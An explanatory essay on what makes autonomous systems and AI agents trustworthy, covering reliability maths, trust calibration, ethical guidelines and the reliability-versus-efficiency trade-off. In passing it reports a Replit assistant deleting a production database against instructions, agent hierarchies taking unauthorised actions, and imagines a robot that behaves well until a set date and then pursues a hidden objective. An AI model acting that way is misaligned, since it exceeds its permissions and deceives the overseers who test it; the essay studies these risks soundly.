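# Trustworthy autonomous systems: what the term requires, and whether reliability and human integration matter more than efficiency

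## What autonomous systems, trust, reliability and efficiency mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its own actions towards a goal, without a person directing each step. Examples include a self-driving taxi and a program that reads a customer's complaint, checks the order and pays the refund. Engineers and psychologists have studied for decades what would justify relying on such systems, and why people so often rely on them too much or too little.

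A small incident in Chicago involves most of the terms this work uses. On Monday 31 August 2026, a runner filmed a cluster of delivery robots blocking the sidewalk, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). The people who had to step into the road had not necessarily ordered anything. ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) carried a statement from the operator, Coco, that a "sidewalk deployment error" had made several robots reroute at the same moment as they left their station for the day. Coco's team cleared the robots within minutes, and the company says it has since corrected the routing behaviour and added safeguards.

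### Autonomy, automation and AI agents

The Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, treats autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to a machine within set boundaries. A system that cannot deviate from fixed rules is automated, however elaborate the rules. An autonomous system has to develop different courses of action and choose among them, using what it detects about the world and its own state. *Autonomous Systems*, a set of NASA slides (Fong, 2018), illustrates the difference with two spacecraft projects. The "A-Train" satellites, which follow one another along the same orbital track, are an example of automation. The Curiosity rover on Mars can drive autonomously from point to point, planning its path from stereo images.

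The distinction is less clear than this suggests. In *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems*, Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues count a rule-based autopilot as autonomous, which the Board's wording seems to rule out. The Board concedes that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense, and sometimes refers to autonomous capabilities instead. For example, a delivery robot might choose its own way around a parked bicycle while a dispatcher sets the address. Autonomy also neither requires artificial intelligence nor follows from it. A recommendation engine uses AI, but Máté and colleagues do not count it as autonomous.

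An AI agent, as the term is now used, is an autonomous system built around a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) that acts through software tools. Definitions vary. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare OpenAI's definition, which stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and choice of tools. This vagueness has practical effects. In a user study by Shome and colleagues, cited by Lassiter and Bent, some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to give it instructions at all because they could not tell how far it would go.

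*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, offers a more usable test, which is whether the system repeatedly plans a step, acts and observes the outcome. A refund agent might plan to look up an order, query the database, find that the parcel arrived after the return window had closed, and plan again. A program that drafts one reply and stops has no such loop. The software around the model can also include approval checkpoints, such as requiring a clerk to sign off every refund above some amount. Changing that amount changes how much autonomy the agent has without changing the model.

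### Why a group can fail when each member works

Coco's fleet is also a multiagent system, meaning several autonomous agents that share an environment and affect one another's results, often with people among them. When several robots change route at once in the same few metres, they become obstacles to each other and to everyone else, even though one robot doing so would be unremarkable.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had a larger version of this problem on 20 December 2025, when a power failure darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day. Occasionally, a car first sends a request for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that these requests spiked and formed a backlog, and that late responses left some cars adding to the congestion.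 Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams.

Cars' requests to the remote service form a queue. If n cars each send r requests an hour and the service can answer c an hour, waits stay short while n × r is well below c. The backlog grows for as long as n × r exceeds c. The outage raised r for a large part of the fleet at once. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have exposed the problem, and Waymo reports that the same procedure had worked in smaller outages.

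A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. That may be hard when remote assistance treats each vehicle as independent. Waymo controlled the whole fleet, but Reid and colleagues warn that when agents belong to different organisations, failures can emerge that no single organisation's controls can address.

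### Fault, error and failure

Ordinary speech uses "fault", "error" and "failure" more or less interchangeably. Engineers keep them apart, mostly along the lines drawn by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the wrong service that the user sees. In Chicago the failure was the blocked sidewalk. The error was presumably a set of bad routes in the robots' software some moments earlier, and the fault was whatever produced those routes. (Coco's "deployment error" is therefore a fault in this vocabulary.)

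A fault does not always lead to a failure. It can lie dormant until some input activates it. Coco's statement mentions both a deployment mistake and a routing behaviour that the company later fixed. This would fit a dormant routing flaw that an unusual deployment activated, but the statement has too little detail to confirm it. An error can also disappear before it does any damage if the software overwrites the bad value or a backup component supplies a good one. Fault recovery means detecting an error before it causes a failure and returning to correct service or, if that isn't possible, switching to reduced service or stopping safely.

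The chain also continues into larger systems, because a component's failure is a fault in whatever contains or depends on it. In San Francisco, a late confirmation was a failure of the remote service and an external fault for the waiting car. The stationary car was in turn a fault in the city's traffic. Robustness is the ability to keep providing acceptable service despite such faults, when inputs, tools or surroundings depart from the normal.

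Avizienis and colleagues note that a service can also fail while meeting its specification, if the specification describes the job badly. That seems to be what happened to Waymo on Saturday. The company says its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment, and it is now revising them to suit the fleet's current size.

### Reliability and availability

Reliability, for Avizienis and colleagues, is continuity of correct service. Krishnan (2003), in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, states it as a probability, the chance that a system survives throughout the interval from 0 to t. The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate, so that a robot with 500 trouble-free hours behind it is exactly as likely to fail in the next minute as one fresh from the depot. Then

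R(t) = exp(−λt)

where R(t) is the probability of running from time 0 to time t without a failure, λ (lambda) is the failure rate in failures per hour, t is the time in hours, and exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The formula follows directly from the assumption. In any short interval the same fraction of the surviving machines fails, so R shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size (dR/dt = −λR), starting from R(0) = 1. The mean time to a failure is 1/λ.

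Suppose a robot fails once per 100 hours on average, so λ = 0.01 per hour. It gets through a ten-hour day without failing with probability exp(−0.1), about 90%. Its chance of lasting 100 hours is only exp(−1), about 37%, even though that is its mean time between failures. A fleet of twenty such robots gets through a ten-hour day without any failure only about 14% of the time.

That last figure assumes that the robots fail independently, but in Chicago a single cause made several fail together. A constant, independent failure rate describes random hardware faults reasonably well. It is a poor model of software flaws because they cause failures whenever the triggering circumstances arise, on every machine that runs the same code.

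Availability is readiness for correct service, and over a long run it comes to

A = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

where A is the fraction of time in working order, MTBF is the mean time between failures (counted here as running time, from the end of one repair to the next failure) and MTTR is the mean time to repair. Quick repairs raise A just as rare failures do. A system that fails every hour and restarts in a second is therefore highly available and quite unreliable. For a search engine this may be tolerable, but hardly for a car on a motorway.

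Hours of operation are a poor measure of an AI agent's reliability, because an agent works task by task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead run each task several times and measure, among other things, whether the outcome repeats. Two refund agents might each get 80% of cases right, but one always fails on the same fifth of cases, such as refunds split across two cards, while the other fails at random one time in five on any case. The consistency score they use is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. The first agent scores 1, because its p is always 0 or 1, and the second scores 0.36. A shop could send split-card refunds to a clerk and let the first agent handle the rest unchecked, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work. An agent that failed every task would also score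 1, so the score means little without the success rate.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a state of the person. The standard definition, from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is unsure of the outcome and has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Much of the literature defines trust more loosely, as a willingness to depend on a system under uncertainty, which is close enough for most purposes.

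Trustworthiness, by contrast, consists of the properties of a system, and of whoever runs it, that make trust warranted. Which properties those are is disputed. Máté and colleagues point out that people can distrust a trustworthy system or trust an untrustworthy one, and Lee and See give an example of each. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the equipment's potential benefits. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

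Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See plot trust against capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below. Someone who trusts a delivery fleet moderately in both sunshine and snow may be about right on average but overtrust it on the worst days. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust.

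The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US expert committee, cites studies in which well-calibrated trust was not enough on its own to produce superior performance. One reason is that a person and a machine may find the same cases hard. Knowing when to overrule the machine then helps very little, because the person would probably get those cases wrong too. The review also notes that relying on a machine that is worse at a task can be sensible if it frees the person for something more important.

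Much therefore depends on human integration, the fit between a system and the roles, procedures, timing and responsibilities of the people it works with. This fit is often most fragile during the handover, the transfer of control or of an unfinished task between machine and person, which never happened on the *Royal Majesty*.

### Efficiency and capability

Efficiency is output per unit of time, money, energy or computation, and people use the word in several senses that can pull apart. For a delivery fleet, speed is the minutes a parcel takes, cost is the dollars per parcel, and throughput is the number of parcels the whole fleet delivers in an hour. Optimality is how close a solution comes to the best possible one. Lassiter and Bent describe a standard measure for navigation that captures it. Each trip scores

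S × ℓ / max(p, ℓ)

where S is 1 if the robot arrives and 0 if it does not, ℓ is the length of the shortest route and p is the length of the route it took; the final score is the average over all trips. A robot that covers 500 metres where 400 would do scores 0.8. Twenty robots that all squeeze down the same shortest sidewalk could each score close to 1 while the fleet's throughput collapses, because the measure takes no account of time.

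Capability is the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, and researchers usually report it as an average success rate. It is distinct from efficiency. An agent that takes an hour and a lot of computation to resolve a disputed refund is capable but inefficient, while one that settles only standard cases, instantly and at almost no cost, is efficient but less capable. Reid and colleagues also distinguish capability, which they define as success under given conditions, from reliability, which is success that holds up across repeated trials.

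These goals often support one another, since a robot stuck on a sidewalk can't make deliveries. But they can also conflict. Waymo's confirmation requests added caution but caused delays, which became the problem during the outage. The company is now giving its cars more information about outages so that they can cross dark junctions with less hesitation. Avizienis and colleagues also warn that unjustifiably high dependability requirements drive up development costs. They give the example of AAS, a US air traffic control project whose original specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year. The new contract of 1994 allowed five minutes.

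People disagree about which goals should give way when reliability and efficiency conflict. One view is that users care more about reliability, recovery from faults and a good fit with human work than about efficiency, and that designers should rank their goals accordingly. The opposing view is that a system that is too slow, expensive or limited helps nobody, however dependable it is.

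## Rival accounts of what makes a system trustworthy

Engineers, regulators and philosophers mean different things when they call a system trustworthy. Suppose a hospital's emergency department installs a triage assistant, a program that reads a patient's vital signs and the nurse's notes and rates how urgently the patient needs a doctor. It is always available and puts 95 patients in 100 in the right category, more than the nurses do alone, but it cannot explain any of its ratings. Whether it deserves trust depends on which account of trustworthiness one accepts.

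### Reliability and accuracy

On the simplest account, a system is trustworthy if people can rely on it to be right. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, treats reliability and accuracy as central for this reason. A sailor can trust a compass that keeps pointing to magnetic north as the ship rolls. If she lands on the wrong shore, she may suspect that iron nails have deflected the needle, which gives her reason to stop trusting it.

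Some other qualities are forms of reliability or ways of achieving it. Devitt calls adaptability a higher-order reliability because people rely on the system to cope with new conditions, as handlers rely on a rescue dog digging through its first avalanche. Redundancy supports reliability by keeping a single fault from stopping the service. The Space Shuttle, for example, flew with four computers working as a redundant set. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes reliability and accuracy as the two central properties in Devitt's account, from which all others stem.

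How much reliability is enough depends on the stakes. Devitt imagines a robot that picks sweet peppers and drops one in ten, which a farmer might tolerate. The same software would be unacceptable in a rescue robot that dropped one child in ten. On this view, the triage assistant is trustworthy if 95% is good enough for emergency medicine. The average could still mislead, since sending a heart attack patient to the back of the queue is far worse than moving someone with a sprained ankle to the front.

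Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, turn a similar idea into a rule for vehicles that share what they see. Several cars approach an intersection and disagree about whether a pedestrian is there. Each car has scores for attributes such as its distance from the pedestrian and its viewing angle. Car s trusts car s′ if

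γ′ᵢ ≥ γᵢ for every attribute i

where γᵢ is the quality of attribute i for car s and γ′ᵢ is its quality for car s′. A car then changes its own belief only when all the better-placed cars it consults disagree with it. Even with only two attributes, some cars can't be ranked, because one is closer and the other has the better angle. The rule also takes no account of why a car reports what it does. A car with a perfect view and hacked software would rank at the top unless security were one of the attributes.

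Besides the two pillars, Devitt's own chapter uses a model from management research in which trust depends on competence (skills, reliability and experience) and integrity (motives, honesty and character). It suggests that integrity may matter more for the companies behind a system than for the machine. The chapter also discusses a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled its human opponent and turned out to be very strong. Devitt argues that if a similar program commanded a platoon and sent soldiers somewhere that made no sense to them, they ought not to trust it, even if it was more competent than human commanders. This argument is hard to reconcile with a view based purely on reliability, and it would count against the triage assistant whenever its ratings baffled the nurses.

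### Lists of qualities

Many engineers prefer to define trustworthiness as a list of properties. Chance and colleagues summarise the five facets of trustworthy software named by the UK's Trustworthy Software Foundation. Safety means operating without harming anyone or anything, reliability means operating correctly, and availability means operating when required. Resilience means recovering from errors quickly and completely, and security means staying protected against malware, hackers and accidental misuse.

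The facets are separate because a system can have one without another. A triage assistant might rate patients perfectly but crash every Saturday night, or run day and night while leaking medical records. The hospital's assistant does well on reliability and availability, but its accuracy figure doesn't show whether it is secure or resilient. Its inability to explain its outputs doesn't count against it, since none of the five facets requires explanations.

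Chance and colleagues offer a longer list that does include them. They reviewed more than 60 papers and standards and grouped terms with related meanings (such as "stable" and "predictable") into eight categories, ordered roughly from most objective to most subjective.

| Category | What it covers | The triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Carrying out the required tasks without failing, within permitted resources | Passes if 95% meets the hospital's requirement |
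| Reliability | Consistent performance for a stated period under stated conditions | Passes if similar patients keep getting similar ratings |
| Robustness | Coping with adverse conditions, repairs, changes and new environments | Unknown until, say, a flu epidemic changes the mix of patients |
| Security | Protection against intrusion, tampering and disclosure | Needs separate tests |
| Compatibility | Exchanging information with users and other systems, and sharing an environment with other agents | Depends on the hospital's record system |
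| Usability | Being available and responsive, and helping users reach their goals | Available, but a bare rating may be hard to act on |
| Regulatability | Being verifiable, explainable and understandable enough to regulate | Falls short |
| Ethical | Doing good, avoiding harm, treating people fairly and preserving human decision making | Doubtful, since nurses have little basis for overruling it |

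Chance and colleagues propose a method for assessing a system. Regulators, developers, users and other stakeholders first choose the qualities that matter for the application and rate the risk attached to each. Assessors find a standard and a metric for each quality, or write a specification if no standard exists. They then gather evidence, using several independent methods for the riskiest qualities (such as mathematical proof, testing and monitoring in service), and check whether the results agree. Specialists get a plot of the scores against the required minimums, and everyone else gets a star rating that summarizes them. A system that falls short goes back for changes, and one that passes may still need monitoring.

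The stars partly reflect how much evidence there is. The top rating requires at least two different kinds of assessment, full compliance with guidelines and extensive work on calibrating users' trust. A low rating may therefore mean that a system is bad, or just that it hasn't been tested enough.

Chance and colleagues built their list by counting terms in the literature, which shows what researchers discuss but may not show what makes trust warranted. They also define a trustworthiness quality partly as a property that promotes reliance or enables adoption, which could include a pleasant voice. Devitt cites an Apple developer's view that people trust Siri, the company's voice assistant, more when it has a better voice, but a better voice would not make the triage assistant's ratings more accurate.

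A list also leaves open what to do when its entries conflict. Chance and colleagues describe a self-driving car in a market square full of pedestrians. The car is safest when stationary, but then its passengers never arrive. Human drivers in the UK creep forward until the crowd parts, but Chance and colleagues do not draw a general rule from this, because the right compromise may vary with the application and the culture. A stationary car can also do harm, as the stalled taxis in San Francisco showed.

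### Ethical principles

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI based its guidelines on four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means, roughly, that people can find out what a system is for, how it works and why it reached a decision. These principles concern how a system affects people, so a system can violate them even when it works as its designers intended.

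The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page says that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and sets out seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Accuracy and reliability both fall under technical robustness and safety. What is central for Devitt is therefore only part of one requirement here.

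The triage assistant does badly on transparency, which calls for explanations suited to the person concerned. A patient who has waited four hours can't find out why, and a nurse who suspects a mistake has little information to check it with. But preventing harm may be a reason to keep the assistant, if every alternative that provides explanations would miss more heart attacks. The principles have no fixed order of priority, so the hospital would have to weigh one against the other. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) quotes the ethicist Alex John London's view that a system's accuracy "relative to viable alternatives must be a central concern" for anyone who wants to secure trust.

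The expert group later turned its requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and the organisations that deploy AI. A hospital or software company that uses the checklist therefore judges for itself whether it meets the requirements.

### Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and warned that it would serve as ethics washing, a display of ethical concern that changes little.

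The argument behind this objection starts from the difference between trust and reliance. Hatherley describes a thief who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and relies on her to do so again. It would be odd to say that the thief trusts her. But a chronically ill man both relies on and trusts the doctor who has supported him for 15 years.

Philosophers explain the difference between trust and reliance in several ways. For Annette Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will, rather than on their dependable habits. For Russell Hardin, I trust someone only if I believe they take my interests into account because those interests are mine. Others hold that relying on someone means predicting that they will do something, while trusting them means judging that they ought to do it.

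Hatherley argues that AI systems fail all these tests. They have no good will, and it makes little sense to blame one for a fatal misdiagnosis. People would blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital instead. AI can therefore be reliable but not trustworthy, much as people can be sure that the sun will rise without trusting it to. On this view, even a triage assistant that made no mistakes and explained every rating would not be trustworthy. Hatherley also warns that if machines outperform doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will depend on systems that cannot have obligations to them.

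Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "trust." Lee and See's definition explicitly allows the trusted party to be a machine, and an engineer who uses it can accept everything Hatherley says about good will. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* notes that some philosophers adapt theories of trust to AI, while others treat trust in AI as different from trust in people.

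Agreeing on terms does not settle who is responsible. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) warns that calling a machine trustworthy can obscure the responsibility of the people and institutions behind it, and presents trust in AI as trust in relationships that the AI mediates. Devitt reaches a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective, arguing that no single person can vouch for every part of a complex system, so people should judge it through groups they have reason to trust, such as regulators, manufacturers and operating staff. A patient would then trust the hospital to have tested the triage assistant and to answer for its mistakes.

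People seem to treat machines as things they can trust, whether or not philosophers agree. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The paper distinguishes performance trust, which concerns whether a system works, from moral trust, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. People's readiness to trust machines does not refute Hatherley, because they can attribute good will to something that has none, but it makes the warning more pressing. Patients might extend moral trust to a triage assistant because it has a kind manner, although its manner is no evidence of how good its ratings are. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) raises the related concern that talk of trustworthy AI encourages people to see machines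 as human.

### Whether good behaviour is enough

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (September 2026), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis argues that trustworthy agency involves more than behaviour. He separates behavioural properties, which an observer can define from a system's inputs and outputs, from cognitive properties, which concern what the system knows and how it reasons. A car may run a red light because it does not represent the rule, or because it represents the rule but gives priority to another goal. An observer in the street could not tell these two defects apart.

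Sifakis's main example is the exam that medical students take. An AI agent could probably pass it as well as a student could, but Sifakis would not let the agent practise on that basis, because the exam doesn't establish judgement, empathy or the ability to justify a decision. People more or less assume that human graduates have these qualities, and they know that a doctor who breaks the rules is liable and can be punished. Jailing a machine would serve no purpose, so responsibility has to stay with the people and organisations that build and run it.

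The argument affects how engineers test systems. They can't test every situation, so they often test the hardest ones and assume the system will handle the easier ones. This is only safe if success in a hard case implies success in a comparable easier one. Sifakis cites simulations in which this did not consistently hold for AI driving systems, so a car that handles a complex intersection might still fail at a simpler one. The triage assistant could have a similar weakness. If it has learned to treat arrival by ambulance as a sign of urgency, it might score 95% this year and much less next year, when the ambulance service starts bringing in milder cases.

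A defender of the reliability view could reply that this is still a concern about behaviour, and that knowledge and reasoning matter as evidence of how a system will perform in untested conditions. This reply works quite well for competence, but a defender who makes it accepts that a good record is not enough. Devitt imagines a robot programmed to behave perfectly until a certain date and then pursue a hidden objective. It would pass every test before that date. One can say that it was never trustworthy, or that its reliability over its whole working life was always low. Either way, assessors would have to look inside it, or at its makers, to find out.

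These accounts can lead to different choices if the hospital can buy a second version of its assistant, which explains each rating but gets only 93 patients in 100 right. Someone who cares only about reliability and accuracy would keep the original, unless the explanations helped nurses catch enough mistakes to make up for the lower accuracy. Under Chance and colleagues' method, the choice would depend on the minimums that the hospital and its regulator had set. The expert group's transparency requirement favours the new version, although rating two more patients in every hundred wrongly is also a harm. Hatherley would call neither version trustworthy. Sifakis's argument gives a reason to check whether the explanations describe the reasoning that produced the ratings, because a plausible story made up afterwards would not show how the assistant will handle the next unusual patient.

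### Restating fairness, honesty and accountability as reliability

What counts as reliable service depends on the specification, so engineers could in principle write fairness, honesty and accountability into it and treat any breach as an ordinary failure.

This works best for fairness, a vague ideal that can be turned into something staff can check every week. The hospital could require the assistant to detect the same share of urgent cases among younger and older patients, and to raise false alarms equally often in both groups. Engineers could then monitor these rates, and if detection among older patients slipped from 90% to 80%, they could trace that failure back to its fault.

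But somebody has to choose the definition of fairness, and reasonable definitions can conflict. The chance that a patient whom the assistant rates as urgent really is urgent is

d × u / (d × u + f × (1 − u))

where d is the share of urgent patients whom the assistant detects, f is the share of non-urgent patients whom it wrongly flags, and u is the share of all patients who are urgent. Suppose d is 90% and f is 10% in both age groups, but 20% of older patients are urgent and only 10% of younger ones. Among 1,000 older patients, the assistant correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 80, so an urgent rating is right about 69% of the time. Among 1,000 younger patients, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 90, so the rating is right only half the time.

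The assistant is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but unfair if fairness requires a rating to mean the same thing for everyone. When the groups have the same d and the same f, both definitions can hold only if the groups also have the same share of urgent patients or there are no false alarms. More generally, Sifakis points out that fairness criteria may conflict and that designers must decide which one applies, to whom and in what circumstances. Better engineering doesn't remove the need for that decision. This kind of unfairness is also a pattern across many patients rather than a failure at a single moment, so measures such as mean time between failures don't capture it well.

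Honesty is harder to restate. Sifakis offers a formula for dishonesty:

says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

An agent lies when it asserts p while its own stored knowledge represents p as false. A test of outputs alone can catch false statements, but it can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. The distinction affects the repair, since an assistant that is wrong about a patient may need better data, while one that misreports its own estimate has a different problem.

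The formula also misses some cases of dishonesty. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) discuss a woman whose new boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She truthfully replies that her ex has been ill for two weeks, but she went on a date with him the night before. A triage assistant could mislead in the same way by telling a worried patient that her blood pressure is normal when it has just rated her chest pain as urgent. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues hold that an act is honest insofar as it gives the other person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in their shared activity. A specification could require the assistant to mention anything relevant to the patient's question, but deciding what is relevant takes judgement in each case. They also argue that honesty applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons. If so, a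 specification can secure accurate and informative answers from a machine, but the result would not strictly be honesty.

Accountability loses the most when it is written as a specification. A specification can require the assistant to record every rating, the data behind it and the nurse who acted on it. That would help with audits, which the expert group considers important for accountability, but even a perfect log does not make anyone answer for a mistake. Sifakis argues that accountability requires identifying who is responsible for which decisions and through what mechanisms, and that no simple technical metric can replace this. The hospital could widen the specification to cover its staff and promise that a named doctor will reply to every complaint within 30 days, but it could meet that target every time with useless replies.

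### Efficiency as part of quality

A specification can include efficiency just as easily. If the hospital requires a rating within 30 seconds, an assistant that takes ten minutes fails, however accurate it is. ISO/IEC 25010:2023, an international standard for software quality, lists performance efficiency as one of nine characteristics, alongside functional suitability, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety.

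Some accounts of trustworthiness also include efficiency. Chance and colleagues illustrate their scoring method with an imaginary swarm of robots that performs its task well but misses the required minimum for idle rate, because there are too many robots for the work. They propose a smaller swarm. Sifakis lists efficiency as a behavioural property, alongside functionality and performance.

The claim that reliability matters more than efficiency makes sense only if reliability means that a system keeps giving correct results over time. If it meant meeting any specification, efficiency would already be part of it. The claim must also allow that any usable system has to meet some minimum speed and stay within some maximum cost. The disagreement is about what to prioritize once a system does both, such as whether a hospital should spend its next budget increase on a triage assistant that is faster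 or on one that makes fewer mistakes.

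## The case for putting reliability before efficiency

An accounts department wants an AI agent to process its suppliers' invoices. Agent A takes one minute per invoice and gets 5% of them wrong. Agent B takes three minutes and gets 1% wrong. Both are fast and cheap enough to be worth using, so the department has to choose between speed and accuracy. The case for B rests partly on arithmetic and partly on empirical claims about how machines and people behave in real use.

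Some researchers say that reliability should come first, but their views are about design and research. They make no general claim about users, and their views don't show what users want. In the position paper *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put safety, which they treat as part of reliability, ahead of performance for AI agents. They hold that no performance goal justifies carrying on once an agent has reached a reliability limit. In *Overview*, Ma, Koenig and colleagues (2017) write about planning collision-free routes for many robots at once. They argue that suiting plans to real workplaces and imperfect robots is at least as important as finding faster planning methods.

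The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in a 2024 essay, *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics*, that for a customer to be happy a robot "must appear to work every time it tries a task". He doesn't say how much speed a customer would give up for that.

### Failures cost more than slowness

If a wrong payment takes a clerk 60 minutes to sort out, the average time per invoice is

T = t + p × C

where t is the minutes the agent takes, p is the share of invoices it gets wrong and C is the minutes that one failure costs. Agent A averages 1 + 0.05 × 60 = 4 minutes. Agent B averages 3 + 0.01 × 60 = 3.6 minutes, so it is the better choice even though it works at a third of the speed. The two agents tie when

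1 + 0.05 × C = 3 + 0.01 × C

which gives C = 2 / 0.04 = 50 minutes. A is better if failures cost less than that, and B is better if they cost more.

The case for B relies on the empirical claim that failures usually lose more time than the break-even figure, and whether that is true depends on the work. If the typical mistake is a misspelt name that the clerk corrects in five minutes, A averages 1.25 minutes and B 3.05. Good backups and quick repairs also lower C, which weakens the case for B.

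The formula weights a minute of the agent's time the same as a minute of the clerk's. If nobody is waiting for the invoice, the agent's time might be worth only a tenth as much. The break-even then drops to five minutes of the clerk's time, and B looks much better. If a customer is waiting on the phone, each of the agent's two extra minutes could be worth more than a minute of the clerk's time, which would help A.

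C is also an average, and a few terrible failures can account for most of it. Suppose 99 failures in 100 each add ten minutes of work, but the hundredth is a payment to a fraudster that adds 6,000 minutes. The average is about 70 minutes, so B is the better choice even though nearly every failure is minor. A department that had seen only thirty failures would probably not have seen one of the large ones, and might well pick A.

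Rabanser and colleagues score the safety of AI agents in a similar way, multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does. They keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. In one of their examples, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Wang and colleagues note that agents take actions nobody can undo, such as sending an email. Failures of this kind can do so much harm that no plausible gain in speed would make up for them.

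### Errors compound

Processing one invoice may take an agent twenty steps, such as opening the file, reading the total and finding the purchase order. If every step has to succeed, and each does so 95% of the time, the probability that the whole task succeeds is

P = qⁿ = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

where q is the success rate of each step and n is the number of steps. Nearly two invoices in three go wrong, although 95% sounds respectable. To get 90% of invoices right, the agent would need to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time, which means failing roughly a tenth as often.

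This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. If they aren't, the share of invoices completed could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, even though each step still works 95% of the time. It would be 95% if all the failures fell on the same badly scanned 5% of invoices, and 0% if they were spread so that every invoice had exactly one. Only testing can show where a particular agent falls in that range.

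Wang and colleagues write that on long tasks, an early error can spread unnoticed through later steps, which makes it harder to find and undo. They add that the original instructions can lose their influence as old plans, search results and error messages pile up in the text the model is working from. If the success rate were 95% for each of the first ten steps and 90% for each of the last ten, only 21% of invoices would come out right, compared with 36% if it stayed at 95% throughout. But an agent that notices a failed step and tries again can do much better than 36%.

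When failures cluster on the same invoices, a chain of steps is more likely to succeed, but one agent is much less useful as a check on another. If two agents each get 5% of invoices wrong independently, both are wrong on only one invoice in 400. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first agent, it catches none of them, and 5% of invoices still go out wrong.

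Pan and colleagues also report that in some hierarchies where agents delegate work to other agents, adding levels of delegation led to more unauthorised actions, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. An accounts department that tracked only completed invoices would see an improvement and miss the unauthorised actions.

### Unpredictable failures make people check everything

Say the clerk needs ten minutes to process an invoice by hand and four minutes to check one that the agent has processed. The agent gets 90% right and fails at random. A clerk who checks everything and redoes the failures spends 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 5 minutes per invoice, so checking has already used up much of the time the agent saved. If a check took nine minutes, the agent would save the clerk no time at all. More generally, an agent whose work needs a full check saves time only if

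v < (1 − p) × m

where v is the minutes a check takes, p is the agent's failure rate and m is the minutes the job takes by hand.

An agent that always fails on the same kind of case, like the refund agent that failed only on split-card refunds, needs much less supervision than one that fails at random. If the 10% of invoices the agent gets wrong were all in foreign currencies, the clerk could do those by hand and leave the rest alone, which would take an average of one minute per invoice. Even an agent that is right 99% of the time takes up 4.1 minutes of the clerk's time per invoice if its failures are random and the clerk checks everything. Rabanser and colleagues draw a similar lesson from safety-critical engineering, where rare failures can be worse than more frequent ones if nobody can predict when they will happen.

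That comparison assumes that the clerk really needs to check everything. For the 99% agent, a full check is worth it only if

0.01 × C > 4.1

where C is now the cost of a failure that nobody catches. This means that C has to exceed 410 minutes, or nearly seven hours. If mistakes cost less than this, the department would do better to let them through, or to check only the largest payments. The argument from checking therefore works only where failures are expensive.

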